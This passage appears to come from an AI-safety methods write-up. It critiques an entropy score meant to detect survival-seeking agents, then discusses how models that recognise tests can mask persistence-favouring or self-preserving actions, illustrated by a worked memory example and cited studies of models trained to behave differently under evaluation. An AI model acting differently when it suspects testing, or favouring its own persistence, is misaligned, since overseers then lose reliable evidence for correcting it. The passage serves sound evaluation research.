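The other four units don't appear in this formula, so they can't affect the score. If somebody tosses two coins separately, you can't tell from the uncertainty about the first coin whether it is linked to the second. The entropy of one half can measure a link when the joint state has no uncertainty, but the protocol's state generally has some. The mutual information between the halves does measure their coupling, and it is zero for every input.

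The score instead reflects how weakly the observed features push four of the hidden units. With the published settings, a unit's entropy peaks at about 0.58, when the features don't push it at all, so four units can reach at most 2.33. In the corridor test, survival-seeking agents averaged 2.22, and task-seeking and random agents both averaged 2.26. All three averages are close to the maximum, so the trained model probably responded very little to the corridor data.

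The perfect separation can still be real, because agents with different aims took different paths, and their features could easily have pushed the units by different amounts. But it isn't evidence of coupling between the halves. Software that added a term linking the units could avoid this error, but its model would differ from the published equation.

Even a corrected version would not examine the agent's internal states. The hidden units belong to the statistical model that reads the agent's path, so two agents that behave identically would get identical scores. The protocol would therefore fail to do what it was meant to do, which was to tell apart agents whose behaviour looks the same.

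### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It cites evidence that models can often recognise tests and that larger models are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark of this ability in frontier models.

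The factorial test could be distorted if some features make the assistant more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose memory doubles the true rate of persistence-favouring actions from 1% to 2%, but also helps the assistant recognise half of the tests, and the assistant never takes such actions in tests it recognises. The measured rate would then be 1% with or without memory, and researchers would conclude that memory had no effect. Keeping the tests out of the assistant's notes would help, but a planner or a budget tracker might also make a scenario look artificial. Researchers should estimate how often the assistant recognises the test in each configuration.

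Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what the models do. The same paper summarises *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) as finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Recognising a test can also make behaviour look worse, as may have happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro suspected that a shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

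More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Researchers could add the lease decision to real records from the kitchen importer, much as Biyani and colleagues did with stop requests in software work. They could also compare the results with logs of the assistant's normal use, though few offices would have logs of 4,640 decisions in which it could waste 100 dollars. With access to the model's activations, they could try to remove the effect of its recognising a test directly. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. An outside evaluator without that access may be unable to reach a conclusion. One has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
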